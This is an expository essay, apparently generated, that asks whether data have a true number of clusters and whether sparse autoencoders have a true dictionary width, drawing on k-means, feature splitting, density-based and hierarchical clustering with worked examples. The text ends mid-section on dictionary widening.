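# Is there a true number of clusters, and is there a true width for a sparse dictionary?

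## Clusters, sparse dictionaries and the number each must be given

Cluster analysis divides a set of objects into groups whose members resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. Biologists use it to group gene-expression profiles, and retailers use it to group customers. Many methods return a partition, in which every object belongs to exactly one group, and the user normally has to supply the number of groups, k, or a setting that determines it indirectly. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether a data set has a correct k. Many hold that it has none until someone specifies what counts as a cluster and what the clusters are for.

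Researchers who study artificial neural networks now face a similar choice. When a network processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, and researchers try to break these vectors into simpler parts to learn what the network computes. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), learns a fixed number of parts, and the researcher chooses that number before training. Since a different number gives different parts, we can ask whether one number is right, meaning that it gives the parts the network itself uses, and whether the long dispute over k has any bearing on the answer.

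### K-means

K-means is probably the best-known clustering method. It looks for k groups $R_1, \dots, R_k$ and k centres $\nu_1, \dots, \nu_k$ that make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\;\sum_{x \in R_i} \lVert x-\nu_i\rVert^2$$

The formula adds up the squared distance from each point to the centre of its group. The usual algorithm alternates between two steps until nothing changes. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, which is the best grouping for fixed centres, and then moves each centre to the mean of its group, which is the best centre for a fixed group.

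Suppose six points lie on a line at 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13, with k = 2 and starting centres at 1 and 2. The point at 1 goes to the first centre and the other five go to the second, whose mean then moves to 8.2. On the next round, 2 and 3 are nearer to the first centre, so the groups become {1, 2, 3} and {11, 12, 13}. The means settle at 2 and 12, and the procedure stops with a total error of 4.

Neither step can raise the error, and the error cannot fall below zero, so the procedure converges, but it may converge to a poor answer. For example, suppose four points lie at the corners of a rectangle four units long and one unit high, and two centres start at the midpoints of the long sides. Each centre is already the mean of its two nearest points, so the algorithm stops immediately with an error of 16, although pairing the points along the short sides would give an error of 1.

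Trying several starts can fix a bad start. Choosing k is harder, because the error that k-means minimises is not enough to settle it. On the six points above, the lowest possible error is 154 for one cluster, 4 for two, 2.5 for three, and 0 for six, when every point is its own cluster. Choosing k by minimising the error would therefore give six clusters. Most people would say that there are two groups here, and the drop from 154 to 4 is a fair reason to say so, but that reason depends on comparing the errors for several values of k and applying a further judgement.

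Some uses of clustering don't require a true number of clusters. Engineers use k-means to compress signals by storing a codebook of k typical vectors and replacing each incoming signal with the index of the nearest one. They choose k based on how many entries they have room to store, and they don't take a larger codebook as evidence of new kinds of signal. The true number comes into dispute when someone treats the clusters as a discovery about the data.

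### The sparse autoencoder

The obvious parts of a neural network are its neurons, the individual numbers in the activation vector, but they are poor units for people trying to understand the network. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. This can work if only a few features are active at a time.

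If the hypothesis is right, an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of a few directions out of a long list. Such a list is a sparse dictionary, and an SAE is a small network trained to learn one. Its output, the reconstruction of the vector x, is

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i ,$$

where b is a fixed offset, each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, and the weight $f_i(x)$ says how strongly unit i is active on x. An encoder computes the weights in one pass:

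$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b)+b_e\big)_i .$$

The matrix $W_e$ and the vector $b_e$ are learned, and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero, so that an SAE can switch most of its units off. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on activity, averaged over the training vectors:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x).$$

A larger λ gives fewer active units and a worse reconstruction. The directions must have length 1 because training could otherwise double the length of every direction and halve every weight, which would halve the penalty without changing the output.

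A latent is one learned unit of the dictionary, made up of a direction and a rule for when it is active. The width, m, is the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons. The sparsity level, often written L0, is the average number of latents active on an input. In the SAE above, λ controls this level indirectly. In a common variant, the TopK SAE, the researcher sets it directly by choosing how many of the largest values the encoder keeps, and the encoder zeroes the rest.

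Width and sparsity level are separate settings, but a comparison between two widths is usually also a comparison between two sparsity levels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a series of SAEs on GPT-2 Small with the same λ throughout. Doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 raised the average number of active latents from 35.2 to 39.5 and lowered the squared error from 2.72 to 2.22.

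A latent is a product of training an SAE. A true feature, if such things exist, is a unit that the network represents whether or not anyone trains an SAE on it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, observes that the features of a trained network are usually unknown, and that an SAE can score well on the standard evaluations while splitting one feature into several latents. We therefore can't count features by counting latents, just as the k chosen for k-means is no evidence of how many groups there are.

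### K-means as a dictionary with one active latent

The likeness between the two problems is exact in one case. Write D for the matrix whose columns are the dictionary's directions, and $z_j$ for the list of weights that rebuilds the point $x_j$. Dictionary learning in its plainest form looks for the D and the $z_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert x_j-Dz_j\rVert^2$$

when each $z_j$ may have only a few nonzero entries. Now allow just one nonzero entry, and require it to equal 1. Each point is then rebuilt as a single column of D, the best column for a group of points is their mean, and the sum is the k-means objective. The columns are the cluster centres, and the width is k. (The columns need lengths of their own here, since there is no free weight to supply them.)

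In *K-SVD*, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) built a dictionary-learning algorithm on this observation, which they found in several earlier reports. Like k-means, the algorithm alternates between finding the weights for a fixed dictionary and improving the dictionary. It reproduces k-means exactly when each point is restricted to one direction with weight 1. Gain-shape vector quantisation is an intermediate case that
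allows each point one direction but leaves the weight free, so points on the same line from the origin can share a cluster however far apart they are.

An SAE finds the weights differently from these algorithms. K-SVD searches for a good sparse combination separately for each point, whereas an SAE has to compute the weights with a single matrix multiplication and a threshold. Bricken and colleagues chose this weaker method partly because they worried that a stronger search might recover features that the network itself cannot read from the activations.

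Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, carried the link over to SAEs. They replace the encoder with a rule that outputs a single 1 for the region in which a point lies, drop the penalty, and get the k-means objective back from the SAE's loss. They also work out what regions a TopK SAE can draw, and for one active latent the result takes a line of algebra. The active latent is the one for which $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ is largest, where $w_i$ is row i of the encoder matrix and $b_i$ its bias. Because $\lVert x-w_i\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 - 2\,w_i\cdot x + \lVert w_i\rVert^2$, this is also the latent for which

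$$\lVert x-w_i\rVert^2-\alpha_i, \qquad \alpha_i = 2b_i+\lVert w_i\rVert^2,$$

is smallest. That is the assignment step of k-means with a head start $\alpha_i$ for each centre, and when all the head starts are equal it is the ordinary nearest-centre rule. An SAE with one active latent is thus a clustering method in the literal sense: it divides the space into as many regions as it has latents and puts each point in one of them.

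Budd and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 100 points in the plane, drawn from three clusters. The SAEs consistently reconstructed the points better than k-means, which replaces each point by its cluster mean, but worse than k-means with a best-fitting line added inside each cluster. Their theory predicts this result, but the test was a toy problem in which they knew the number of clusters because they had made the data.

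When several latents can be active together, the number of regions can far exceed the number of latents. A TopK SAE with 4,096 latents, two of them active at a time, has more than eight million possible pairs, and each pair can have its own region. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. If two latents can be active at once, the dictionary needs six, one for each colour and one for each shape. If only one can be active, it needs nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". K-means would also need nine clusters. The two dictionaries describe the same objects equally well, and the suitable width depends on the sparsity level, which someone also has to choose.

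### Feature splitting and the conjecture of 2023

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing width on the same small model, with the same penalty coefficient, and compared the latents. Their clearest example concerns base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. At width 512, one latent responded to base64 and seemed to be active on every token (the chunks in which a language model reads text) of a base64 string. There were three such latents at width 4,096 and many more at 16,384. They called this feature splitting, in which a wider dictionary has several more specific latents in place of one latent in a narrow dictionary.

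The three latents at width 4,096 looked like an error until the researchers examined when each was active. One was active mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. This distinction helps predict the next token, because the software that splits text into tokens would have merged two neighbouring digits into one, so a lone digit is unlikely to be followed by another. The digit latent did raise the probability of digits much less than the letter latent did. The third latent puzzled the researchers until they noticed that its strongest examples decoded into readable text. The small model treated encoded text differently from other encoded data, which nobody had thought to look for.

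That is good evidence that the finer distinctions come from the network and not from noise in training the SAE. It is weaker evidence for any particular width. A distinction can be real at width 4,096 without 4,096 being the right width, just as two breeds of dog can really differ without breed, rather than species, being the right way to group animals. The latents at successive widths also don't form a simple family tree, since Bricken and colleagues report that latents may both split and merge from one width to the next.

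Their own explanation is a conjecture that there is an idealised set of features which dictionary learning would return at unlimited width. They suppose that these "true features" often come in bunches of similar ones whose directions lie close together. A narrow dictionary has too few latents for each member of a bunch, so training returns one that covers the same ground less specifically. If so, they say, finding the "correct number of features" matters less than one might think, since a dictionary that is too narrow still gives a usable summary. On this picture a correct number still exists, and a dictionary that misses it is less detailed but not false. They called themselves agnostic on whether networks are at bottom composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they noted that similar latents turned up when they repeated the work on a second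 model.

With unlimited k, k-means puts every point in a cluster of its own, and the SAE's loss has the same weakness when width is unlimited. Suppose each training vector has its own latent, whose direction points from the offset b to that vector. One active latent then reconstructs the vector perfectly. No other perfect reconstruction has a lower penalty, because a weighted sum of unit directions is never longer than the sum of its weights. The encoder can pick out each vector separately as long as none is a weighted average of the others. So with unlimited width, minimizing the loss alone need not recover the true features.

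No actual SAE comes near this extreme. The widest one that Bricken and colleagues trained had about 61,000 training vectors for each latent. But the extreme case shows that the conjecture needs support from outside the loss. That support could come, for instance, from the variety of ways in which features combine, which are too many for a dictionary of any practical width to list one by one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a uniqueness theorem under roughly that kind of assumption in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*.

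The conjecture describes what Leask and colleagues call a canonical set of units, one that is unique (no other set does as well), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They doubt that SAEs find such a set, because of experiments in which they moved latents between dictionaries of different widths and decomposed the latents of one SAE with another. A partition can be held to a similar standard, except that it is always complete, since every point already lies in some group. Statisticians have fought over the other two properties, uniqueness and indivisibility.

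### What the precedent could prove

Aharon and colleagues used the link with k-means to design an algorithm, and Budd and colleagues used it to describe the geometry of SAEs. One can also use it to argue from precedent. Statisticians have long looked for the true k without agreeing on a way to find it, and many have concluded that there isn't one. K-means is dictionary learning with one active latent, so the search for a true width is probably the same search and will end the same way.

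The argument so far is not enough, because k-means is a special case of sparse dictionary learning, and a difficulty in a special case need not carry over to the general one. The coloured shapes show how it might disappear. When features combine, each colour appears with several shapes, which is evidence for six separate parts, and a scheme that gives each item a single label could not use that evidence. Activation vectors also come from a network that computes with them and that researchers can experiment on, while a table of customers may have nothing comparable behind it. However, the general case adds a second free setting, the sparsity level, which gives two reasonable people more ways to end up with different dictionaries. The k-means precedent is a reason to suspect that dictionaries have no true width, but this has to be tested on dictionaries themselves.

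"There is no true width" can mean several things, so it also matters which of them the argument is meant to establish. One is that no true number exists. If points are spread evenly along a road, k-means will cut the road into k equal pieces for any k, and nothing about the points favours one k over another. Activations could be like this if a network represented some quantity, such as the date of an event, along a smooth curve. A wider dictionary would then cut the curve more finely, and the 2023 conjecture would be false at least for that part of the network.

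A different claim is that a true number exists but cannot be found from the data. Peng and colleagues argue that atomic features exist, and say that their number is unknown and probably very large. They also point out that if two of these features always occurred together in the data, no method could separate them. More data of the same sort would not help, but data containing one feature without the other might, so a researcher who accepts this conclusion has good reason to keep looking.

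Finally, the right number may depend on the purpose. A clothing firm that makes three sizes and one that makes eight can divide the same body measurements differently without either being mistaken. Some numbers are still plainly bad once a firm has settled what it can charge and how many sizes a shop will stock. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend trying several SAE widths and keeping the one that suits the task, which is consistent with their stated uncertainty about whether canonical units exist. Even if a network had exactly a million true features, a dictionary of a thousand latents might be more useful to someone who wanted an overview.

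## What would make a clustering true

A clothing firm knows what its sizes are for, and that purpose narrows down how many it should make. A biologist sorting specimens wants to find out how many species there are, but Hennig (2018), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that she also has to make choices before her question has an answer. People cluster for different aims, these aims require clusters with different properties, and the properties often conflict. One data set can therefore have several true clusterings, each true relative to some aim.

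### Aims and the properties they require

Hennig calls a clustering aim realist if the researcher wants to discover real structure, and constructive if she wants to divide the data for a practical reason, whether or not the groups differ in any deep way. Delimiting species is a realist aim. Biologists often define a species by interbreeding, but they rarely have records of which animals interbreed, so they work from genes or body measurements and have to judge how interbreeding shows up in them. Two groups in separate regions may be less alike genetically than one would expect of a single species, yet still belong to one because they could interbreed. The data may also contain clusters at several levels, since species divide into subspecies and are grouped into genera. The biologist has to decide how much similarity a species requires.

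Grouping people into social classes falls between the two kinds of aim. Marx defined classes by ownership of the means of production, while others use occupation, education, wealth or patterns of contact. The variables a researcher picks when clustering survey data largely determine which classes she can find. A Marxist would say the classes are a real feature of society. Someone else might say the inequality is real but has no sharp boundaries, and classes are a convenient way to describe it.

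Hennig lists thirteen properties that people may want clusters to have, and some of them conflict. Two of them are that a cluster should be a connected region where the data are dense and that its members should be close together. A long, thin band of points can meet the first requirement but badly fail the second, because its ends may be far apart. A widespread species might form such a band in the data, and k-means, which penalises large distances within a cluster, would tend to split it.

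Choosing clusters that each have a good central example can also conflict with choosing clusters separated by clear gaps. If a picture library shows users one image for each cluster, every image in the cluster should resemble that image, and this may require splitting a dense region into neighbouring clusters with no gap between them. Stability and homogeneity conflict as well. A few broad clusters will often reappear in a new sample, but they may be too mixed for someone who needs the members of each cluster to be nearly alike.

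Even a single property can have several versions. "Distances within a cluster should be small" could refer to the largest distance or the average. A single outlier can make the largest distance too big for the group to count as a cluster while hardly changing the average.

The machine learning researchers von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012) had come to a similar view a few years earlier. In *Clustering*, they argue that clustering algorithms are hard to compare mainly because nobody can judge the result without knowing why the user is clustering and what she will do with the clusters. They propose a taxonomy of clustering problems so that researchers can evaluate similar applications in the same way. They expect this to be more useful than searching for an algorithm that is best in every domain, which they think cannot exist.

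### Three places to look for the truth

Hennig describes three ways a researcher can define exactly what the true clusters are for her purpose. They differ in what makes a clustering true.

She can define the true clusters from the data alone, for instance as whichever k groups minimise the k-means error. This makes k-means the best method by definition. That is reasonable if she wants k representatives with the smallest average squared distance to the points, since the groups that achieve this are then the right ones. But the definition takes k as given, so she can't use it to choose k. It also concerns only the points she has, whereas most researchers regard their data as a sample and want to generalise.

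She can instead use external information, such as labels that the algorithm doesn't see. Researchers often test clustering methods on measurements of 150 irises, which botanists had already sorted into three species. Hennig points out that meaningful labels need not match clusters in the data. If men and women give similar answers to an attitude survey, for example, a good method would not separate them. There may also be other, equally real categories that nobody recorded.

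Sometimes the only external standard is how the data look to the reader. Authors often use a ball of points surrounded by a ring to show that k-means fails. The ball and the ring have the same centre, so k-means with two centres can't separate them. Suppose the ball has radius 1 and the ring has radius 10. Two points on opposite sides of the ring are 20 apart, while no point of the ball is more than 11 from any point of the ring. The largest distances in the data are between members of the same "true" cluster. Whether k-means has failed therefore depends on whether the user wants clusters that are separated by gaps or clusters whose points are close together.

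Finally, she can assume that a probability model produced the data and define the clusters by the model. The most common choice is a mixture, in which the density of the data is

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\pi_j f_j(x).$$

The model generates each point by picking component j with probability $\pi_j$ and then drawing from the density $f_j$, which is often a Gaussian (a bell curve). The true clusters are the components. This definition seems the most promising for someone who wants a true k, because it makes k a fact about the process behind the data. It requires the model to be exactly right, since even a slight error can change the number of components. There is a difficulty even when that requirement is met.

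### Five components and four modes

If two Gaussians on a line have equal weights and standard deviation 1, and are centred at −a and a, the second derivative of their combined density at the midpoint is a positive number times $a^2-1$. When a is less than 1, this is negative, and the density has a single peak halfway between the centres, even though the model has two components.

Hennig gives a richer example, a mixture of five Gaussians in the plane. Their centres are (0, 0), (0, 5), (40, 2.5) and (70, 2.5), with two Gaussians of different spreads sharing the last centre. The density has only four modes, or local peaks. The valley between two of them is shallow, so the places where the density exceeds a suitable level form three separate regions. K-means with k = 5 returns five clusters that don't match the five components.

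There are therefore five, four or three clusters, depending on the definition. Hennig specified the distribution himself, so we already know everything about it, and more data would not help us choose a definition.

The best count depends on what the points are and what the count is for. Suppose the points are measurements of bolts, and the two Gaussians with a common centre come from two machines that aim for the same size, one less precisely than the other. The components and the modes would both be real. An engineer who wants to repair the less precise machine should count the components. A shopkeeper who wants to know which sizes are common has no reason to distinguish the machines and should count the modes.

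### Clusters as regions of high density

One reply is that statisticians should have defined clusters by density from the start. In his 1975 book on clustering, John Hartigan suggested that clusters are regions of high density separated by regions of low density. This is close to what people mean when they say a scatter plot has three clumps. The definition allows clusters of any shape and doesn't require the data to come from a particular family of distributions.

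Hartigan's definition uses level sets. For a density f and a level λ (unrelated to the sparsity penalty of an SAE), the level set is

$$L(\lambda)=\{x : f(x)\ge\lambda\},$$

and the clusters are its connected pieces. We can picture the density as a landscape and λ as the height of the sea, so that the clusters are the islands. As Chacón (2014), in *A Population Background for Nonparametric Density-Based Clustering*, points out, this gives clustering a definite target in the population, which many methods lack.

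The number of islands depends on the height of the sea. Some statisticians see this as a harmless choice of resolution, but Chacón gives an example in which no level is satisfactory. Suppose a landscape has three peaks in a row, of heights 9, 8 and 3, with a valley at height 5 between the first two and a valley at height 1 between the last two. When the sea is between 1 and 3, there are two islands, one of which contains both high peaks. Between 5 and 8 there are again two islands, but the low peak is under water. No sea level gives three islands, though the landscape has three peaks.

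*Moving Up the Cluster Tree with the Gradient Flow* (2021) notes that an analyst can choose the level to give a desired number of clusters, but then she has usually set that number herself. Level sets also leave out every point below the chosen level, so they don't partition the population.

Chacón prefers to define clusters by the modes, or peaks, of the density. Each point belongs to the peak we reach by walking uphill from it along the steepest route. The borders between clusters are like watersheds, and on a line they are the lowest points of the valleys. In the landscape with three peaks, this gives three clusters without anyone having to choose a level. Chacón also shows that, under mild conditions on how the density is estimated, the clusters found from data approach the ideal ones as the sample grows.

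This is a serious answer to anyone who says that k can't be a fact about a population, because the number of modes of a smooth enough density is such a fact. But it is not the only one. *Fully adaptive density-based clustering* (2014) removes the choice of level in a different way, by estimating the lowest level at which the density splits into more than one piece. Both rules are precise and follow Hartigan's idea, but on our landscape the second gives two clusters, which differs from the number of modes.

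The number of modes is also hard to establish from data. Hennig cites a 1988 result by David Donoho that for any density and any sample size, there are densities with many more modes that are too similar to the original to distinguish with a sample of that size. This doesn't contradict Chacón, whose estimates become correct as the sample grows. But a statistician with a finite sample can't be sure she has found every mode unless she decides in advance to ignore bumps below a certain size.

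The argument for true clusters is stronger for data where none of this matters. The six points from the k-means example would count as two clusters on almost any view. They lie in two dense regions with a wide gap between them, and the points in each region are close to one another and to their mean. Real data are sometimes like this, and then the groups will serve many purposes. Hennig accepts that even someone with a constructive aim, such as a firm dividing up its market, would do well to find such groups if they exist.

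How often real data have such clear clusters is an empirical question, and there is some reason for caution. Ben-David (2018), in *Clustering*, claims that different clustering algorithms often give drastically different results, and that this makes the choice of algorithm the field's most significant challenge. There is also no agreed test for whether a data set has clear clusters. Hennig notes that researchers have proposed several reasonable notions of "clusterability" that contradict one another in many situations.

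### Why the choice is not arbitrary

Hennig rejects the idea that clusters are whatever the analyst likes, drawing on what the philosopher Hasok Chang calls active scientific realism. Chang defines reality as whatever is not subject to our will, and knowledge as the ability to act without being frustrated by reality's resistance. Researchers can therefore choose their concepts but can't control the results of applying them.

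Hennig has advised researchers who realised only after seeing the results that small clusters were useless to them, or that the clusters had to relate to an outside variable they had not thought to include. They then had to change what they asked for. He thinks such revisions are legitimate, though they will normally need confirmation on new data. He objects to choosing variables because they produce the clusters one hoped to promote. In his view, clustering becomes scientific when researchers state openly what they are looking for and why, even if they don't all arrive at the same clusters.

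Philosophers have had a similar disagreement about natural kinds, which are classes that supposedly exist whether or not anyone classifies things that way, such as the chemical elements. HLRS's *Does clustering identify natural kinds?* summarises an exchange between David Watson and Tom Sterkenburg. Watson claimed that some clustering algorithms can identify some natural kinds. Sterkenburg objected that the algorithms are not guaranteed to do so in general. Watson replied that he had meant only that clustering, or something very like it, is an essential part of any effort to identify them.

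Watson's weaker claim seems right to the extent that scientists have to group things before they can test the groups. But it gives little support to any particular k. The user chooses the data and the measure of distance, and if the algorithm then finds a natural kind, that may be mostly because of those choices. Evidence that the group is a natural kind would have to come from outside the clustering, for example from its usefulness in predicting things that weren't in the algorithm's data.

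Hennig shows that "How many clusters are there?" is several questions, but each of them could still have one true answer. Once the engineer says that she is counting machines, there is a correct number, and she may be able to find it by walking around the factory. Someone who believes in true features could similarly argue that "cluster" is vague but "unit that the network represents" is precise enough to have one answer. Whether it is precise enough depends on how we define the phrase.

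### Which definition a true feature relies on

A researcher who looks for true features has a realist aim, and she is in a similar position to a biologist who has body measurements but no breeding records. Something would be a true feature because of its role in the network, but the SAE receives only activation vectors. She needs to explain how that role shows up in the vectors, and she can use any of Hennig's three kinds of definition.

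A researcher could use the data alone to define the true features as those in the dictionary with the lowest loss. She would first have to fix the width and the sparsity penalty, just as she would have to fix the number of clusters in k-means. The conjecture of Bricken and colleagues avoids fixing a width, but it needs a standard from outside the loss, as the case of one latent per training vector showed.

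Human labels can supply a standard for whether a clustering is true. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses a test based on the first letters of words, which Chanin and colleagues devised in 2024. A simple linear model finds the direction in the activations that carries the first letter. The test then selects the latents that best detect the letter and counts the words on which they fail. It also counts the letter as split among several latents if adding another latent raises the F1 score for detection by more than 0.03. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

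This test is useful because everyone agrees which words begin with S. But as with the irises, the labels show only whether the dictionary contains a distinction that people make, not whether the network makes it too. Suppose a network had one feature for words beginning with a capital S and another for words beginning with a small s. An SAE that found both would describe the network correctly, but the test might still penalize it for splitting.

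The third option is a model of how the activations arise. Peng and colleagues postulate that every activation vector is exactly a weighted sum of a few directions from a fixed list, and the true features are the directions on that list. This is the counterpart of defining clusters as mixture components. Of the three, only this option gives a definite number of features without anyone choosing a width or supplying labels. But that number is the number of true features only if the postulate is at least approximately true, which Peng and colleagues treat as something to test.

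### Are split latents the true ones?

The choice of definition matters most when researchers try to explain feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found that a narrow dictionary had a latent that was active on "the" in mathematical prose. A wider dictionary had one latent for "the" in writing about topology and abstract algebra, and another for "the" in writing about complex analysis.

One conjecture is that the most finely split latents are closest to the truth. Critics have proposed instead that the network has a feature for the word "the" and separate features for topics, and that the SAE combines them into composite latents. These specific latents would then be less fundamental than the features they combine, and a wider dictionary may just contain more composites.

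Training can produce composites because using one latent for two features reduces the sparsity penalty each time they occur together. Suppose two features have directions at right angles, and both are active with strength 1. Two separate latents reconstruct their sum at a penalty of 2λ, where λ is now the sparsity coefficient. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions needs a weight of only √2, so it reconstructs the same vector at a penalty of about 1.41λ.

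The composite does take up a place in the dictionary, and another feature may lose out as a result. Suppose there are three true features and room for three latents. The first two features sometimes occur alone and sometimes together, and the third always occurs alone. We can compare a dictionary of the three true features with one that drops the third and adds a composite of the first two. Let p be how often the first two occur together and q how often the third occurs. If every weight takes its best value and the offset is zero, the dictionary with the composite has the lower loss when

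$$p\left[(2-\sqrt{2})\lambda-\frac{\lambda^2}{4}\right] > q\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2.$$

With λ = 0.5, this happens when the pair is more than about 2.4 times as common as the third feature. The SAE would then have a lower loss if it left out a true feature and added a false one.

But calling the composite "false" assumes that we already have a list of true features. If the true features were just the ones that minimise the loss, the composite would be true by definition. The critics may well be right, but they need a standard other than the loss, as does anyone who says that k-means gets the ball and the ring wrong.

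The two hypotheses can also give very different totals, as with the coloured shapes. Ten words and twenty topics could make two hundred specific features or thirty simple ones. The difference may seem to be only a matter of what we choose to count, as it was with Hennig's five Gaussians.

I don't think it is only that, because the hypotheses make different claims about the network.

 

Similar directions for "the" in topology and "the" in complex analysis don't show whether these are features in their own right or sums of simpler ones. If the simple features are all at right angles and equally strong, the sums "the" plus topology and "the" plus complex analysis have a cosine similarity of ½, because they share a part. Bricken and colleagues' conjecture also leads us to expect directions that lie close together. A better test is to estimate a direction for "the" and a direction for topology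 from other text, then check whether their sum equals the direction for "the" in topology. If it does, the specific latent adds nothing that the simple features don't already provide. If there is a remainder and the network uses it, there is some reason to count the combination as a feature in its own right.

A network could also have features of both kinds. Peng and colleagues allow the list to include a general feature along with its more specific versions. They predict that general latents that disappear when a dictionary widens should come back when it widens further.

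## Hierarchical clustering and what changes when a dictionary widens

Hierarchical clustering returns a tree of groups within groups, called a dendrogram, so a biologist who finds both species and genera in her data can keep both. If SAEs of different widths were levels of one such tree, the question of the true width would matter much less. Every width would describe the same features at a different granularity, and a researcher could use a narrow dictionary for an overview and a wide one for detail.

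### A tree for eight numbers

Agglomerative clustering, the usual way to build a dendrogram, starts with every point in its own cluster and keeps merging the two closest clusters until only one is left. *Methods of Hierarchical Clustering* (2011) describes these algorithms as greedy, because they make the best merge available at each step. The user must choose how to measure the distance between two clusters. Single linkage, one of the oldest rules, uses the smallest distance between a member of one cluster and a member of the other.

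Suppose the data are the numbers 0, 1, 4, 5, 20, 21, 24 and 25. Four pairs of neighbours merge at distance 1, the smallest distance. The gaps between 1 and 4 and between 21 and 24 are both 3, so at distance 3 the pairs merge into two groups of four. These two groups merge at distance 15, the gap between 5 and 20. To get a partition, the user cuts the tree at some distance and keeps the clusters that exist there.

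| Distance of the cut | Clusters |
|---|---|
| below 1 | eight single numbers |
| from 1 up to 3 | {0, 1}, {4, 5}, {20, 21}, {24, 25} |
| from 3 up to 15 | {0, 1, 4, 5}, {20, 21, 24, 25} |
| 15 or more | all eight numbers together |

Write u(x, y) for the distance at which x and y first share a cluster. Here u(0, 1) is 1, u(0, 5) is 3 and u(0, 25) is 15. For any three points,

$$u(x,y)\le \max\{u(x,z),\,u(z,y)\}.$$

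A distance with this property is an ultrametric. Ordinary distance on a line doesn't have it. The points 0 and 5 are 5 apart, but the point 4 is 4 away from 0 and 1 away from 5.

The inequality makes the groups nest. Suppose we put two points together whenever u is at most t. If x belongs with z and z belongs with y, then x belongs with y, so the points fall into separate groups. Raising t can merge these groups but never split them. Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, represent dendrograms as ultrametrics and prove that single linkage is the only method that satisfies a certain set of axioms.

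*The Shape of Data and Probability Measures* (2015) gives the formula for u under single linkage:

$$u(x,y)=\min_{x=x_0,\dots,x_r=y}\ \max_i\ d(x_i,x_{i+1}),$$

where d is the original distance. We travel from x to y by hopping between data points, and choose the route whose longest hop is as short as possible. The route from 0 to 5 through 1 and 4 has hops of 1, 3 and 1, so u(0, 5) is 3.

According to *On Hamming-Lipschitz Type Stability of the Subdominant (Minmax) Ultrametric* (2026), single linkage computes the largest ultrametric that never exceeds the original distances d. If v is another ultrametric that never exceeds d, then on any route from x to y, v(x, y) is at most the longest hop measured by v, which is at most the longest hop measured by d.

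Once the analyst has chosen a distance and a linkage rule, the data determine the tree. The number of clusters, k, is not set until she cuts the tree.

The linkage rule can change the tree. Complete linkage uses the largest distance between members of two clusters, where single linkage uses the smallest. On the eight numbers, it finds the same groups as single linkage, but they form at distances 1, 5 and 25. On the numbers 0, 2, 5 and 9, the two rules build different trees. Both first merge 0 and 2. Single linkage then adds 5 to that pair, because 5 is closer to 2 (distance 3) than to 9 (distance 4). Complete linkage merges 5 with 9 instead, because it measures the distance from 5 to the pair by the farther member, 0 (distance 5).

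*Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) sets out four requirements for a hierarchical method. Single linkage meets them if it merges tied clusters all at once, but complete linkage with the same tie rule does not. Infinitely many other methods also meet the requirements, and some of these methods produce incompatible trees. Every method that meets the requirements produces a tree containing the clusters that are sufficiently well separated from the other points. The rest of the tree depends on the method as well as the data.

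### Levels that last

A defender of a true k could reply that some cuts are better than others. Any cut between 3 and 15 gives the same two clusters, so an analyst who picks the distance carelessly will probably still find them, and small measurement errors won't change them. Perhaps the true partition is the one that lasts over a long range of distances. This works well on the six points from the k-means example (1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13), which merge at distances 1 and 8 and form two clusters at every distance in between.

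The eight numbers have two such levels. The partition into four pairs lasts while the distance triples from 1 to 3, and the partition into two groups of four lasts while it grows fivefold from 3 to 15. The clusters are equally well separated at both levels if we divide each cluster's distance from the nearest number outside it by the cluster's diameter. This ratio is 3/1 = 3 for the pairs and 15/5 = 3 for the groups of four.

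The defender could insist on the longest-lasting level, which here is the one with two clusters. But we can measure how long a level lasts by taking either the difference or the ratio between the distances at which it starts and ends. Take the numbers 0, 1, 5, 6, 18, 19, 23 and 24, which merge at distances 1, 4 and 12. The level with two clusters lasts longer by difference, at 8 units compared with 3 for the level with four clusters. But the level with four clusters lasts longer by ratio, because the distance grows fourfold during that level and only threefold during the level with two.

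The data don't determine which measure is right. The groups that single linkage finds depend only on the order of the distances, so replacing every distance by its logarithm leaves the groups unchanged. But taking logarithms turns ratios into differences, and so changes which level lasts longest. Standard numerical indices for choosing k don't determine the right measure either, because some give two clusters for the original eight numbers and others give four.

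Levels that last are still evidence of structure. If the eight numbers were measurements of animals, a biologist would have good reason to take both levels seriously. The reply fails only because it doesn't show that one of them must be the true level.

### Whether a wider dictionary is a lower cut

Widening a dictionary for the eight numbers themselves doesn't move down the tree. An SAE's directions have length 1, and a line has only two such directions, left and right. If the offset lies between 5 and 20, one latent can reconstruct the four larger numbers with four different weights, and another can reconstruct the four smaller ones. A third latent could only repeat one of these directions. Evenly spaced numbers would also give a dictionary of two latents, for the same reason.

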